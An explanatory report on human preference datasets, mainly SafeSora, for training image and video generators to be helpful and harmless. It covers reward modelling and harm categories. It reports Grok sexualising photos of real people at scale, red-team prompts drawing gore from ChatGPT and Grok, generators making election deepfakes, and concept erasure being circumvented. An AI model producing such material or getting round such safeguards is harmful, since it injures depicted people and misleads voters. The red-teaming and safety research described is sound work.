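# Human preference datasets for making image and video generators helpful and harmless

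## How generators learn from human preferences

Image and video generators make a picture or a clip from a written prompt. Developers build them by training neural networks on very large collections of captioned images and video, and the generators can produce sexual, violent, hateful or deceptive material. To change this, developers can show people the outputs, record which ones they prefer, and train the generator on those records. A collection of these records is called a human preference dataset. Some datasets record only which output people think looks better or fits the prompt more closely, while others also record which one they think is less harmful.

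In *SAFESORA* (2024), Dai, Chen and colleagues presented the first large dataset of human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness in video generation. It holds 14,711 prompts, 57,333 videos and 51,691 pairs of videos, which paid annotators compared separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper calls video generators "large vision models", a term that elsewhere can also mean models that interpret images, such as a program that names the objects in a photograph. This report covers models that only interpret images just where they serve as tools, for instance to write captions or to check an output for harm.

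### From noise to a picture

Diffusion is the predominant method for making images and video. The idea is to train a network to undo damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took training images and mixed random noise into them over 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the picture remained. A formula gives the noisy image at any step t directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

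Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the steps. With the settings in that paper, the image has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500 and the noise a weight of 0.96. At step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts ε. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise, over many random images and steps.

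To make a new image, the program runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts a scaled part of that prediction. It then adds a little fresh noise, except at the last step. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so one prompt can yield several outputs for people to compare.

The 2020 models took no text. To make a generator follow a prompt, developers also give the network the caption, both in training and at every denoising step. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) describes this set-up formally. The network comes to rely on captions because they make the noise easier to predict. For example, a brown smear is more likely to be a dog if the caption mentions a dog. At generation time, the user's prompt replaces the caption and steers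 each step. Many systems work on a compressed encoding of the image instead of its pixels, and video generators commonly do the same with an encoding of the clip.

Not every leading generator is known to work this way. OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model uses diffusion, some other method or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Collecting preferences takes only two outputs and a judge, whatever the generator's design, but some of the training methods depend on that design.

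### Common is not the same as wanted

The training error measures how well the network can restore the pictures in the collection, given their captions. It doesn't measure whether a picture is good or fit to show anyone. If most of the pictures captioned with some ordinary word are sexualised, the network can lower its error by tending to produce sexualised pictures for that word.

The captions are also rough. The raw captions that Alibaba's Wan Team describes in *Wan-Image* (2026) consist of users' tags, the alternative text that websites attach to images, page titles, and snippets from the surrounding article, none of which were written as instructions for making an image. The team adds machine-written descriptions and scores each image on more than 20 dimensions, such as aesthetic quality, watermarks and greasy-looking textures, with stricter thresholds in the later stages of training.

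Filtering can also target harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes classifiers that prevent or reduce the use of harmful content in training, including sexual content involving minors. But a generator can still combine things it learned from separate, harmless pictures, so OpenAI also checks requests before generation and images afterwards. On test prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, these safeguards blocked 21.9% of cases for one of the two models in the card, and 1.09% of cases ended in an unsafe image that the user would have seen. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of cases. Unlike these checks, preference training is meant to change what the generator itself makes.

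Developers routinely use preference training, mostly to improve quality. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on images that people had checked by hand, but finds that this supervised training does not fully capture preferences about style, composition and how consistently the image follows the prompt. *Z-Image* (2025) describes fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate scoring model, and then reinforcement learning.

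*A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a video generator against four scoring models, which rate the look of the whole video, the look of single frames, the quality of the motion, and the match between video and prompt. None of the four scores harm, and the paper leaves basic safety to the earlier fine-tuning stage. A generator can therefore go through a full round of training on human preferences without anyone having asked a human about harm, so "trained on human feedback" is by itself weak evidence that a generator is safer.

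### Preference pairs

A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) reproduces some pairs from a public dataset. In one pair, the preferred image shows two portals and the rejected image shows only one. In another, two androids hold hands in the preferred image but only stand together in the rejected one. Both outputs share a prompt because otherwise a judge might choose based on the subject, for example by preferring portals to androids.

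Judges who give marks out of ten have to apply the same standard as each other and hold it steady over hundreds of items. Comparisons don't need this consistency, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argued about rating conversations with chatbots. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) gives an example with three photographs: a person clearly smiling, a person clearly not smiling, and a borderline face. People who must label each face "smiling" or "not smiling" will have trouble with the third, but nearly everyone can easily say that it is less of a smile than the first.

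The measurements mostly support this, although they come from paintings and captions, not judgements of harm. In the most careful comparison, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W), the experts' rankings scored 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which could have explained the gap, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

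The evidence on speed is thinner. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) timed only five people, who took 10.71 seconds for a comparison of paintings and 27.28 seconds for a score, so comparing took about 60% less time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people which of two captions fitted its image better, and reported that comparing took less time on average than scoring. Any two raters agreed on 95% of the comparisons on average, but the first eight of the ten questions were easy, because the two items' known scores differed by at least 1.9 points on a five-point scale. Comparing two slightly violent videos from the same prompt would be a much harder test.

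Comparing and scoring may also measure different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports an experiment in which annotators scored pairs of language-model answers side by side. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the order implied by these scores was inconsistent with the scores given to the same answers individually. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they see answers together. If so, a preference dataset partly reflects the effect of comparing, and is not just a less noisy version of the scores people would have given each answer alone.

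### Turning choices into scores

A heap of choices is awkward to train on, because a generator will go on to make outputs that no annotator has seen. The usual remedy is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, R. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, links that number to the choices. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power R, the chance depends only on the gap between the scores:

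$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made come out as likely. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\text{preferred})-R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

with the natural logarithm. Dai and colleagues use this loss on SafeSora.

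If the preferred video in a pair scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5, the gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73. The model therefore gives the annotator's choice a 73% probability, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other video, the gap would be −1.0 and the loss 1.31. The last column below gives the slope of the loss, which is how strongly training on the pair pushes the two scores apart.

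| Gap (preferred minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the actual choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model learns a lot from pairs it gets wrong and almost nothing from pairs it already gets right by a wide margin. The formula can also account for disagreement among annotators. If 73 of 100 prefer video A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1.0 higher than the other video. But the formula can't represent who disagreed. If one group of people always finds a scene offensive and another never does, a single score per video averages their views into one moderate rating.

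A more awkward limit is that the scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to the score of every output for a prompt changes neither the gaps between them nor the loss. A score of 2.5 therefore means nothing alone, and when every pair in the data shares a prompt, the formula gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts. This is a nuisance for aesthetics, and Zhao and colleagues dealt with it by anchoring the scale to the ratings on which their experts agreed. It is more serious for harm. An annotator can say which of two gory videos is less gory, and the dataset will then list a gory video as the preferred one for harmlessness. No number of comparisons between bad outputs can establish that either is acceptable. That requires an absolute judgement, which SafeSora's annotators make by also marking each prompt and video with any of 12 categories of harm that apply.

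The reward model can then be used to train the generator. Xue and colleagues generate a group of videos for one prompt, score each finished video with the reward model, subtract the group's average score and divide by the spread of the group's scores. Training then makes the above-average videos more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constant, since anything added to every score for that prompt cancels out. The problem of two gory videos remains, because when every video in a group is gory, the mildest still scores above average and training makes it more likely.

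### Helpful, honest and harmless

SafeSora's two questions come from work on language models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) proposes that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) includes only helpfulness and harmlessness in its title, and reports that these two goals are in tension. For example, refusing a dangerous request avoids the harm a full answer would cause, but also withholds most of the help it would give.

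An annotator asked only which of those two answers is "better" has to decide privately whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more, and the dataset records the choice without the reason. One annotator may penalize the refusal while another rewards it. Two projects from 2023, BeaverTails and Safe RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), collected the two judgements separately, so that one answer could win on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. Whoever trains on the data can then decide explicitly how much of one to give up for the other. Josef Dai, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang worked on both projects and then on SafeSora, which applies the same split to video but has no separate label for honesty.

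The language models in those papers are long out of date, but the labelling method has lasted, though it doesn't transfer perfectly to generators. A language model can decline a request and explain why, or offer a warning, and a reader may find that fairly helpful. Dai and colleagues point out that a video generator has no obvious equivalent. It is hard even to define what a refusal would look like as a video, let alone train a diffusion model to produce one, so they expect helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict more sharply in generators.

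## Choosing which harms the data should address

Dataset designers have to decide what counts as harm before annotators can judge which of two videos is more harmful. A generator can only learn to avoid harms that the prompts bring out and that annotators know to look for. The harms already reported from current products are a sensible place to start, although most of the reports come from journalists and campaign groups rather than controlled studies.

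### What current generators produce

The best-measured case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok alter photographs of real people, often to undress them, and Grok posted the results on X. Grok made 4.6 million images between 29 December and 9 January, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of all the images were sexualised, and CCDH estimated that 23,000 of those showed children.

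Other counts were lower than CCDH's 65%. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. With a sample of 20,000, chance can shift CCDH's figure by less than one percentage point, so the estimates probably differ because of what each group chose to count, a choice that anyone writing instructions for annotators also has to make.

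The figure for children is less certain. Each image in CCDH's sample represents about 230 on X, so the estimate of 23,000 is based on only about 100 sampled images, and sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented. The 3 million may therefore include many images to which nobody objected. The scale was still large enough for Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, to open a formal investigation of X on 12 January. X restricted the feature two days later.

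ChatGPT had a different failure, producing sexual and violent images that the user had not asked for. In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had given ChatGPT a prompt that named no subject and got back gory and sexualised pictures, including a dead woman covered in blood and a frightened woman who was tied up. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard said it could still obtain disturbing images. A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had found the same behaviour in Grok. Professional testers went looking for these images, so the cases are good evidence of what the products can make but not of how often an ordinary user would see it.

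The third body of evidence is about deception. In the spring of 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, asked six image generators for fake election material, and all six produced some. The results included images of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and of a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The institute repeated the tests in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one of the companies had made real safety improvements.

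That company was OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the spring but now consistently answered the election-fraud prompts with cartoons, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Meta AI got worse, producing a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini made more realistic images than before and no longer put a visible watermark on them, although an invisible one remained, as EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes. The other generators changed little. The title "More willing than ever" is strong for such mixed results, but it would be just as hard to call them progress. In 2024, Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* had reported election disinformation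 in 41% of tests on four generators, and two years later every generator in the Brennan Center's tests could still make it.

### Who the harm falls on

These cases differ in who gets hurt, and so in what an annotator would need to know to recognise the harm.

Harm to viewers is the simplest case. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the ChatGPT problem, told the BBC that the images had left him "shaken, and in tears". Annotators are viewers too, so they can judge this kind of harm by looking at the images, though doing so exposes them to it.

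Annotators can't always tell from an image whether it harms the person depicted. A picture of a woman in a bikini may show someone who doesn't exist, a model who agreed to it, or a schoolteacher whose former pupil uploaded her photograph, and an annotator may have no way to tell which. Companies also have different rules for depicting people. When the Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six generators to place fifteen well-known people at a protest, it found that the restrictions varied, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself you can too*.

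Stereotypes hurt groups, and they tend to show up only across many outputs. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes an older test in which researchers gave generators people's names and little else. The tools systematically put some of the women in headscarves, and linked some names to angry people who seemed close to violence. The harm comes from producing a headscarf nearly every time for a certain kind of name, since there is nothing wrong with any one of those pictures by itself.

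Deception hurts the public, including people who never see the image but live with the result of an election or a panic. The drop-box image would be harmless as a still from a television drama but becomes harmful when someone posts it as news.

### SafeSora's twelve categories

Dai and colleagues found no earlier research on harm categories for generated video, so they borrowed from the Motion Picture Association's film ratings and a framework from the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The ratings tell parents what a film contains, and the GARM framework helped advertisers decide what content their ads should not appear beside.

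Image datasets often use a shorter list. I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of test prompts that Schramowski and colleagues released in 2023, has seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. CoProV2, a later collection of paired safe and harmful images, uses the same seven. The two lists match only approximately:

| SafeSora's harm tag | Nearest category in I2P and CoProV2 |
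|---|---|
| Adult, explicit sexual content | Sexual content |
| Animal abuse | Violence or shocking images |
| Child abuse | Violence or illegal activity |
| Crime | Illegal activity |
| Debated sensitive social issue | None |
| Drugs, weapons, substance abuse | Illegal activity, in part |
| Insulting, hateful, aggressive behaviour | Hate or harassment |
| Violence, injury, gory content | Violence or shocking images |
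| Racial discrimination | Hate |
| Other discrimination | Hate |
| Terrorism, organised crime | Illegal activity or violence |
| Other harmful content | None |

SafeSora's list divides crime and discrimination more finely, but it has no tag for self-harm, which an annotator would have to file under violence or "other". Its tag for "debated sensitive social issue" looks odd outside advertising, where a company may not want its advertisement beside a film about abortion even if the film isn't harmful. A generator trained to avoid every such issue would become less useful to anyone who wants to comment on politics.

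Dai and colleagues argue that the twelve categories are distinct because no two tags have a correlation above 0.5 across the videos. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they also suggest that annotators may have stopped looking for further tags once they found the most suitable one, which would lower the correlations even if the categories overlapped a great deal. They acknowledge that the tags also vary with annotators' culture and education. The main purpose of the tags is to get annotators thinking before they choose the safer video.

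Neither list has a category for deception or for using a real person's likeness without consent. The Grok images could have gone under sexual content and perhaps harassment, but those labels would not distinguish a picture of an invented adult from a picture of someone's colleague. The fake memo about ineligible voters would probably have been tagged only as "other". The origin of SafeSora's list helps to explain the gap, since film raters and advertisers consider how an audience will react to finished material and did not have to plan for a machine that makes pictures of a named person on request. Later lists can fix this, and T2VSafetyBench, a video-generator test set from the same year as SafeSora, includes public figures and misinformation.

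A missing category can also affect products. Ahmed recounts that when the Brennan Center's testers were working with Grok, it replied that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities". A chatbot's account of its own rules is poor evidence of the company's policy, but if no list mentions a harm, nobody has to collect data on it.

### When the harm depends on the prompt

SafeSora's annotators tag and compare text-video pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the video generated from it. Dai and colleagues chose this unit because a video that looks harmless on its own can be harmful given its prompt.

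Whether a video is harmful can depend on its prompt. A clip of a hand drawing clear liquid into a syringe is harmless if the prompt asked for a nurse preparing a vaccination, but it depicts drug abuse if the prompt asked for someone preparing heroin. A classifier given only the video has to label both cases the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. A classifier given only the prompt can't tell whether the generator made what the user asked for or produced something else, such as a glass of water.

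The tag on the heroin clip seems to record that the generator complied with a bad request, not that the video did any damage. Someone who comes across the clip on a website, without the prompt, sees a syringe, and it would hurt them no more than the vaccination clip would. The tag is still useful for training. A generator that produces only a syringe when asked for heroin use will probably depict it better after the next upgrade, and its developers would want to correct this behavior now. The tag is less suited to measuring harm in the world, because a count of tagged pairs will include videos that could not upset or mislead anyone who saw them without the prompt.

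Harm that comes from the prompt is also hard to capture with preference pairs. Both videos in a pair share a prompt, so if the prompt alone makes a syringe harmful, the syringe is harmful in both. The annotator can then find one video safer only if it departs from the request, for instance by leaving out the syringe, which usually makes it less helpful. Some of SafeSora's safer videos may have become safer this way by accident. Tags for different harms appeared together less often on the videos than on the prompts, and Dai and colleagues suggest that the generators of the time followed instructions poorly and dropped some of the harmful content.

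A text-video pair can hold only limited context. In the Grok affair, the crucial context was often a photograph the user supplied, but SafeSora's prompts contain only text. The pair also excludes anything that happens after generation, such as someone captioning or posting the video.

### The alternatives to preference data

Collecting human judgements of harm is slow and expensive, and exposes people to unpleasant material. Developers can use other tools alongside preference training or instead of it.

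The earliest way to intervene is to clean the training data. A generator trained on little gore should be worse at producing it. Nightingale thinks that the images he got from ChatGPT reflect its training data. If so, stricter cleaning would help when users get violent images without asking for them. But cleaning does little about harmful images made from harmless elements. Photographs of ballots, drop boxes and official letterheads are ordinary pictures, and a generator trained without them would be useless for illustrating a civics textbook. Cleaning also doesn't protect the people in the Grok images, because their photographs were supplied after training. And a developer who notices a new harm after release has to retrain the generator to address it by cleaning the data.

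Filters on prompts and outputs are much quicker to change. A prompt filter has little to detect when the prompt is innocuous, as it was in Mindgard's tests. An output filter can catch the resulting images, but not reliably. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026), classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual images. The images come from an effort to find the classifiers' weaknesses, so the miss rate in everyday use may well be lower.

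Filters have a more basic weakness when the developer publishes the generator for anyone to download. The filter is a separate program that runs before or after the generator. A company can make sure it runs on the company's own servers, but people who download the generator can run it without the filter. Tidy (2023), in *AI image generators giving rise to child sex abuse material*, linked a rise in such material to the spread of open-source generators.

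Deleting a concept changes the generator itself, so the change goes wherever the file goes. Gandikota and colleagues proposed a well-known version in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). A diffusion model's noise prediction for an image x at step t shifts when the model also receives a word c, such as "nudity". The method retrains the network so that the word shifts the prediction the other way:

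$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the word's original effect, and η sets how strongly to reverse it. When η is 1, the word pushes the picture away from nudity as strongly as it used to push it towards nudity. The method needs no new images or annotators because the old network supplies everything in the formula.

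Concept erasure requires a developer to name what should be removed. This suits nudity or a particular artist's style better than harms that come from combinations. To stop a generator from making fake pictures of a politician's arrest, a developer could erase the politician or erase arrests, but either would rule out many legitimate pictures. Erasure can also be incomplete. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham and colleagues tested several erasure methods and recovered supposedly erased concepts from the generators.

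Preference data can handle some of what these tools miss. Annotators only have to judge that one result is worse than another for the same request, without naming what makes it harmful. Their judgements can take the prompt into account and reflect differences of degree, so a generator could learn to show a battle without focusing on the wounds. Like deletion, preference training changes the generator itself, so nobody can undo it by not running a separate program.

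Whether an image is acceptable seems to depend a good deal on the generator's own tendencies, not only on filters. In about 77% of OpenAI's test cases for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the safeguards blocked nothing and the image was still acceptable, though some of those prompts may have been unlikely to provoke a harmful image.

None of this shows that preference training is the best way to make a generator behave well. Someone who downloads a generator can undo the change by training it further, which takes more effort than removing a filter but is still feasible. A generator may also behave well on the kinds of prompt the dataset covers and badly on others. ChatGPT's improvement on election images isn't evidence for preference training either, because OpenAI could have achieved it by retraining the generator, rewriting prompts before they reached it, or adding a new filter. An outside tester would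 see the same cartoons in each case.

### Harms that comparisons suit badly

Some harms are a poor fit for preference pairs, however good the list of categories is. The clearest example is material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children. To record a pair, a laboratory has to make two outputs, store them and show them to an annotator, and each of those steps would be a crime in many countries. Illegal images have already ended up in a large training collection by accident. A comparison would also be pointless, because nobody wants the generator to prefer a milder version.

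Developers can collect preference pairs on related lawful material, such as sexual images of adults, and hope that training on them also makes the generator less likely to produce sexual images of children. The laws against child sexual abuse material that limit data collection also limit testing whether this works.

Companies therefore rely on detection. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new tool for finding child sexual abuse material in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI built it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation, and is giving selected companies free access, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). The classifier scores each unfamiliar image to help human reviewers decide what to look at. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the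 same number of abusive ones. A flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive, and reviewers would have far fewer innocent family photographs to look through.

Comparisons between two images are also poorly suited to addressing stereotypes, because a stereotype is a pattern across many images. An annotator who sees two portraits generated for a Turkish name can judge which is more respectful, but can't tell that 90 of the next 100 will show a headscarf. If the annotator always prefers the portrait without one, the generator may learn never to draw headscarves, which is a new stereotype. Developers need to count how often headscarves appear across many outputs to find the problem, and set a target for the whole set to fix it.

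Deception is the hardest of these harms to address because so little of it is visible. If both videos in a pair show a convincing ballot-stuffing scene, an annotator can pick the less deceptive one only by picking the less realistic one, and a generator trained on enough of those choices would learn to make worse videos. Small details can also matter more than realism. In one of the Brennan Center's tests, Runway's generator was asked for a scene of ballot tampering and replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, but otherwise produced the scene as requested. An annotator in a hurry could easily have judged that video as harmful as a version with ballots.

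ChatGPT's cartoons suggest that comparisons could still help reduce deception. If annotators saw a photorealistic memo beside an obvious cartoon of one, and knew that the question was about deception, most would probably choose the cartoon, and a generator could learn to switch styles for requests like that. This would make the generator less useful to people with honest reasons to want a realistic picture, such as a film-maker who needs an image of a polling station, because annotators can't distinguish them from propagandists by the prompt and image alone.

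For that reason, some of the work has to happen after generation, by helping people find out where a picture came from. So far this is not going well. When the Brennan Center's testers asked chatbots whether the fake election images were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

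## Defining helpfulness and harmlessness as separate targets

Annotators need a question to answer about each pair of outputs, as well as a list of harms to look for. SafeSora's annotators decide which video is more helpful and, separately, which is safer. Dai and colleagues do not strictly define either word. Annotators first answer some narrower questions, then make the overall judgement as they see fit.

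### What makes a video helpful

For helpfulness, annotators first compare the two videos in four ways.

Instruction following is how well the video matches the prompt, including its objects, actions and style. The annotators' guide gives the example of a video of a deer running on a stormy sea, which is impossible but does well because it matches the prompt. Correctness is whether things have the right shape and obey physics, unless the prompt specifies otherwise. A video of honey hanging in mid-air above a slice of bread does badly. Informativeness is mostly about movement, since a video should offer more than a photograph. A video of a boy on a moving swing is informative, but one of a goddess who should be walking through a forest is not if the camera only pans across a still picture of her. Aesthetics is which video the annotator thinks looks better.

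Of the four aspects of helpfulness, instruction following correlates most strongly with the overall preference, at 0.85. If the first and second videos in a pair each win about half the time, this means the same video wins for instruction following and overall in more than nine pairs out of ten.

Dai and colleagues conclude that annotators prioritise instruction following without being told to, but the guide hinted that they should. Its only worked example of an overall helpfulness judgement compares two videos made from a prompt about a cartoon man and woman running across a bridge. The first video shows only one of them. The second shows both, and the guide rates it more helpful even though it is worse on correctness and aesthetics and about equal on informativeness. Annotators who had studied this example could reasonably have decided that instruction following outweighs the other criteria.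 They also made the four narrower choices just before the overall one, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. Still, 0.85 is high enough that "helpful" in SafeSora mostly means that the video followed the prompt.

Informativeness correlates only weakly with the other three and sometimes conflicts with them. Dai and colleagues suggest that more movement makes a video longer and more complicated, which gave the generators of the time more chances to make mistakes.

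### What makes a video harmless

For harmlessness, annotators consider each video together with its prompt, tick any of the 12 harm categories that apply, and then choose the safer of the two text-video pairs. The guide describes the safer pair as more compatible with moral, legal and ethical standards, but leaves the weighing to the annotator. The main constraint is a later check, in which Dai and colleagues treat an answer as noise and mark it invalid if the annotator chose a video with a harm tag as safer than one with none.

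If both videos have tags, the annotator chooses the less harmful one. In the guide's example, both videos are sexual and the less explicit one is safer. If neither has a tag, the annotator still has to choose, even when the question makes little sense. For one prompt in the paper, about an adorable creature among lush greenery, the annotators found both videos safe. They preferred the first on helpfulness and all four parts of helpfulness, but recorded the second as safer for no obvious reason. Some harmlessness preferences on ordinary prompts are probably noise, or just reflect which video the annotator liked more.

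For most of the harm categories, the guide also lets a video count as harmful just for fulfilling a harmful instruction, as with the syringe. So when a prompt is harmful, following it is both the main part of helpfulness and a reason to tag the video as harmful.

### One preference, two possible meanings

One prompt in SafeSora asks for a cinematic shot of dead, bloodied astronauts floating in space. Annotators compared a video generated from the original wording with one generated from an expanded version that also asks for zooms, muted colours and bright red blood. They thought the second video followed the instructions better and was more correct and informative, but they preferred the look of the first. Overall, they judged the second video more helpful and the first safer.

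If the dataset had recorded only which video was "better", annotators could reasonably have picked either one. An annotator thinking about the user would pick the expanded version, and one thinking about gore would pick the original. Training on the first choice makes a generator follow prompts more closely and possibly produce more gore, while training on the second makes it produce milder videos and possibly follow prompts less closely. This ambiguity is common with harmful prompts, because the video that follows the prompt more closely often shows more of the harm.

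The annotators also put no harm tag on either astronaut video, so they preferred the original version on harmlessness over a video they had already judged safe. If both are acceptable, a developer might sensibly want the more helpful one, but the harmlessness preference alone would favor the other, so the tags and the preference have to be read together.

Researchers can also tell annotators how to resolve the ambiguity. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images for each prompt. Their annotation guide says that a less toxic image should usually rank above a more toxic one that matches the prompt better. It allows an exception if the more toxic image matches clearly better, is only slightly more harmful and does not touch on a sensitive subject. This rule makes a single ranking much easier to interpret, but it also fixes the trade-off during annotation.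 A developer who later wants to weigh harm more heavily would need new rankings.

With separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, the developer can change the trade-off without asking anyone to look at the videos again. Suppose models trained on SafeSora score the expanded astronaut video 1.0 points higher than the original on helpfulness and 0.5 points lower on harmlessness. The expanded version wins if the two scores count equally, but the original wins if harmlessness counts more than twice as much as helpfulness. Someone still has to choose the weights, and SafeSora includes no guidance on how to do so.

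### How often the two judgements disagree

Dai and colleagues call a prompt safety-critical if it is likely to lead to a harmful video. On these prompts, 53.39% of the helpfulness preferences contradict the harmlessness preferences. They present this as confirmation that the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, already found in language models, also exists in video generation.

The 53.39% disagreement rate between helpfulness and harmlessness preferences is only weak evidence that the two conflict, because unrelated choices would disagree 50% of the time. If each video wins about half the time, the rate is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.07, compared with 0.85 between instruction following and helpfulness. Knowing which video an annotator found more helpful therefore barely helps predict which one they found safer. The slight tendency to disagree is probably real, since SafeSora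 likely has more than 20,000 pairs from safety-critical prompts, and chance alone would rarely shift the rate by even one percentage point in a sample that large.

An average disagreement rate close to 50% could hide a strong conflict in some pairs. Suppose the two preferences disagree 80% of the time when at least one video shows the harm, but only 30% of the time when neither does, because annotators then tend to choose the video they like for both questions. If about 47% of the pairs were of the first kind, the overall rate would be 53.39%. The 80% and 30% rates are invented, but such a mixture is plausible. SafeSora contains 26,201 videos from safety-critical prompts and about 13,600 videos with a harm tag, so at least 48% of the videos from safety-critical prompts have no tag. Many pairs must resemble the astronaut pair, where the annotator had to choose the safer of two apparently safe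 videos.

The paper doesn't report how often the preferences disagree on ordinary prompts, so it's unclear whether the 53.39% rate for harmful prompts is unusually high. If the rate for ordinary prompts were also about 50%, the type of prompt would hardly matter. In the paper's eight full examples, the preferences disagree for all four safety-critical prompts and one of the four ordinary ones, but eight examples chosen as illustrations can't settle the question. The dataset is public, so anyone could calculate the rate for ordinary prompts and for pairs in which at least one video has a harm tag.

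Comparing whole generators gives better evidence of a conflict. Dai and colleagues scored four open generators with one model trained on the helpfulness preferences and another trained on the harmlessness preferences. VideoCrafter2 scored higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness, while ModelScope showed the reverse. The sample is small and the scores come from models rather than people, but this is the pattern one would expect if the generators that follow prompts best also follow harmful prompts best.

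### Why a generator can't easily refuse

A language model refuses in text, the same medium it uses for everything else. Its training text contains many examples of people refusing requests, readers understand a refusal immediately, and the same few sentences work for thousands of requests.

A diffusion model has no built-in way to refuse a prompt. It cannot stop and reply in words, and the captioned photographs it is trained on don't include a standard picture that means "no". A developer would have to choose a refusal image, such as a black screen, a blur or an unrelated landscape, and train the generator to produce it only for prompts it should refuse. Researchers have since tested some refusal images of this kind.

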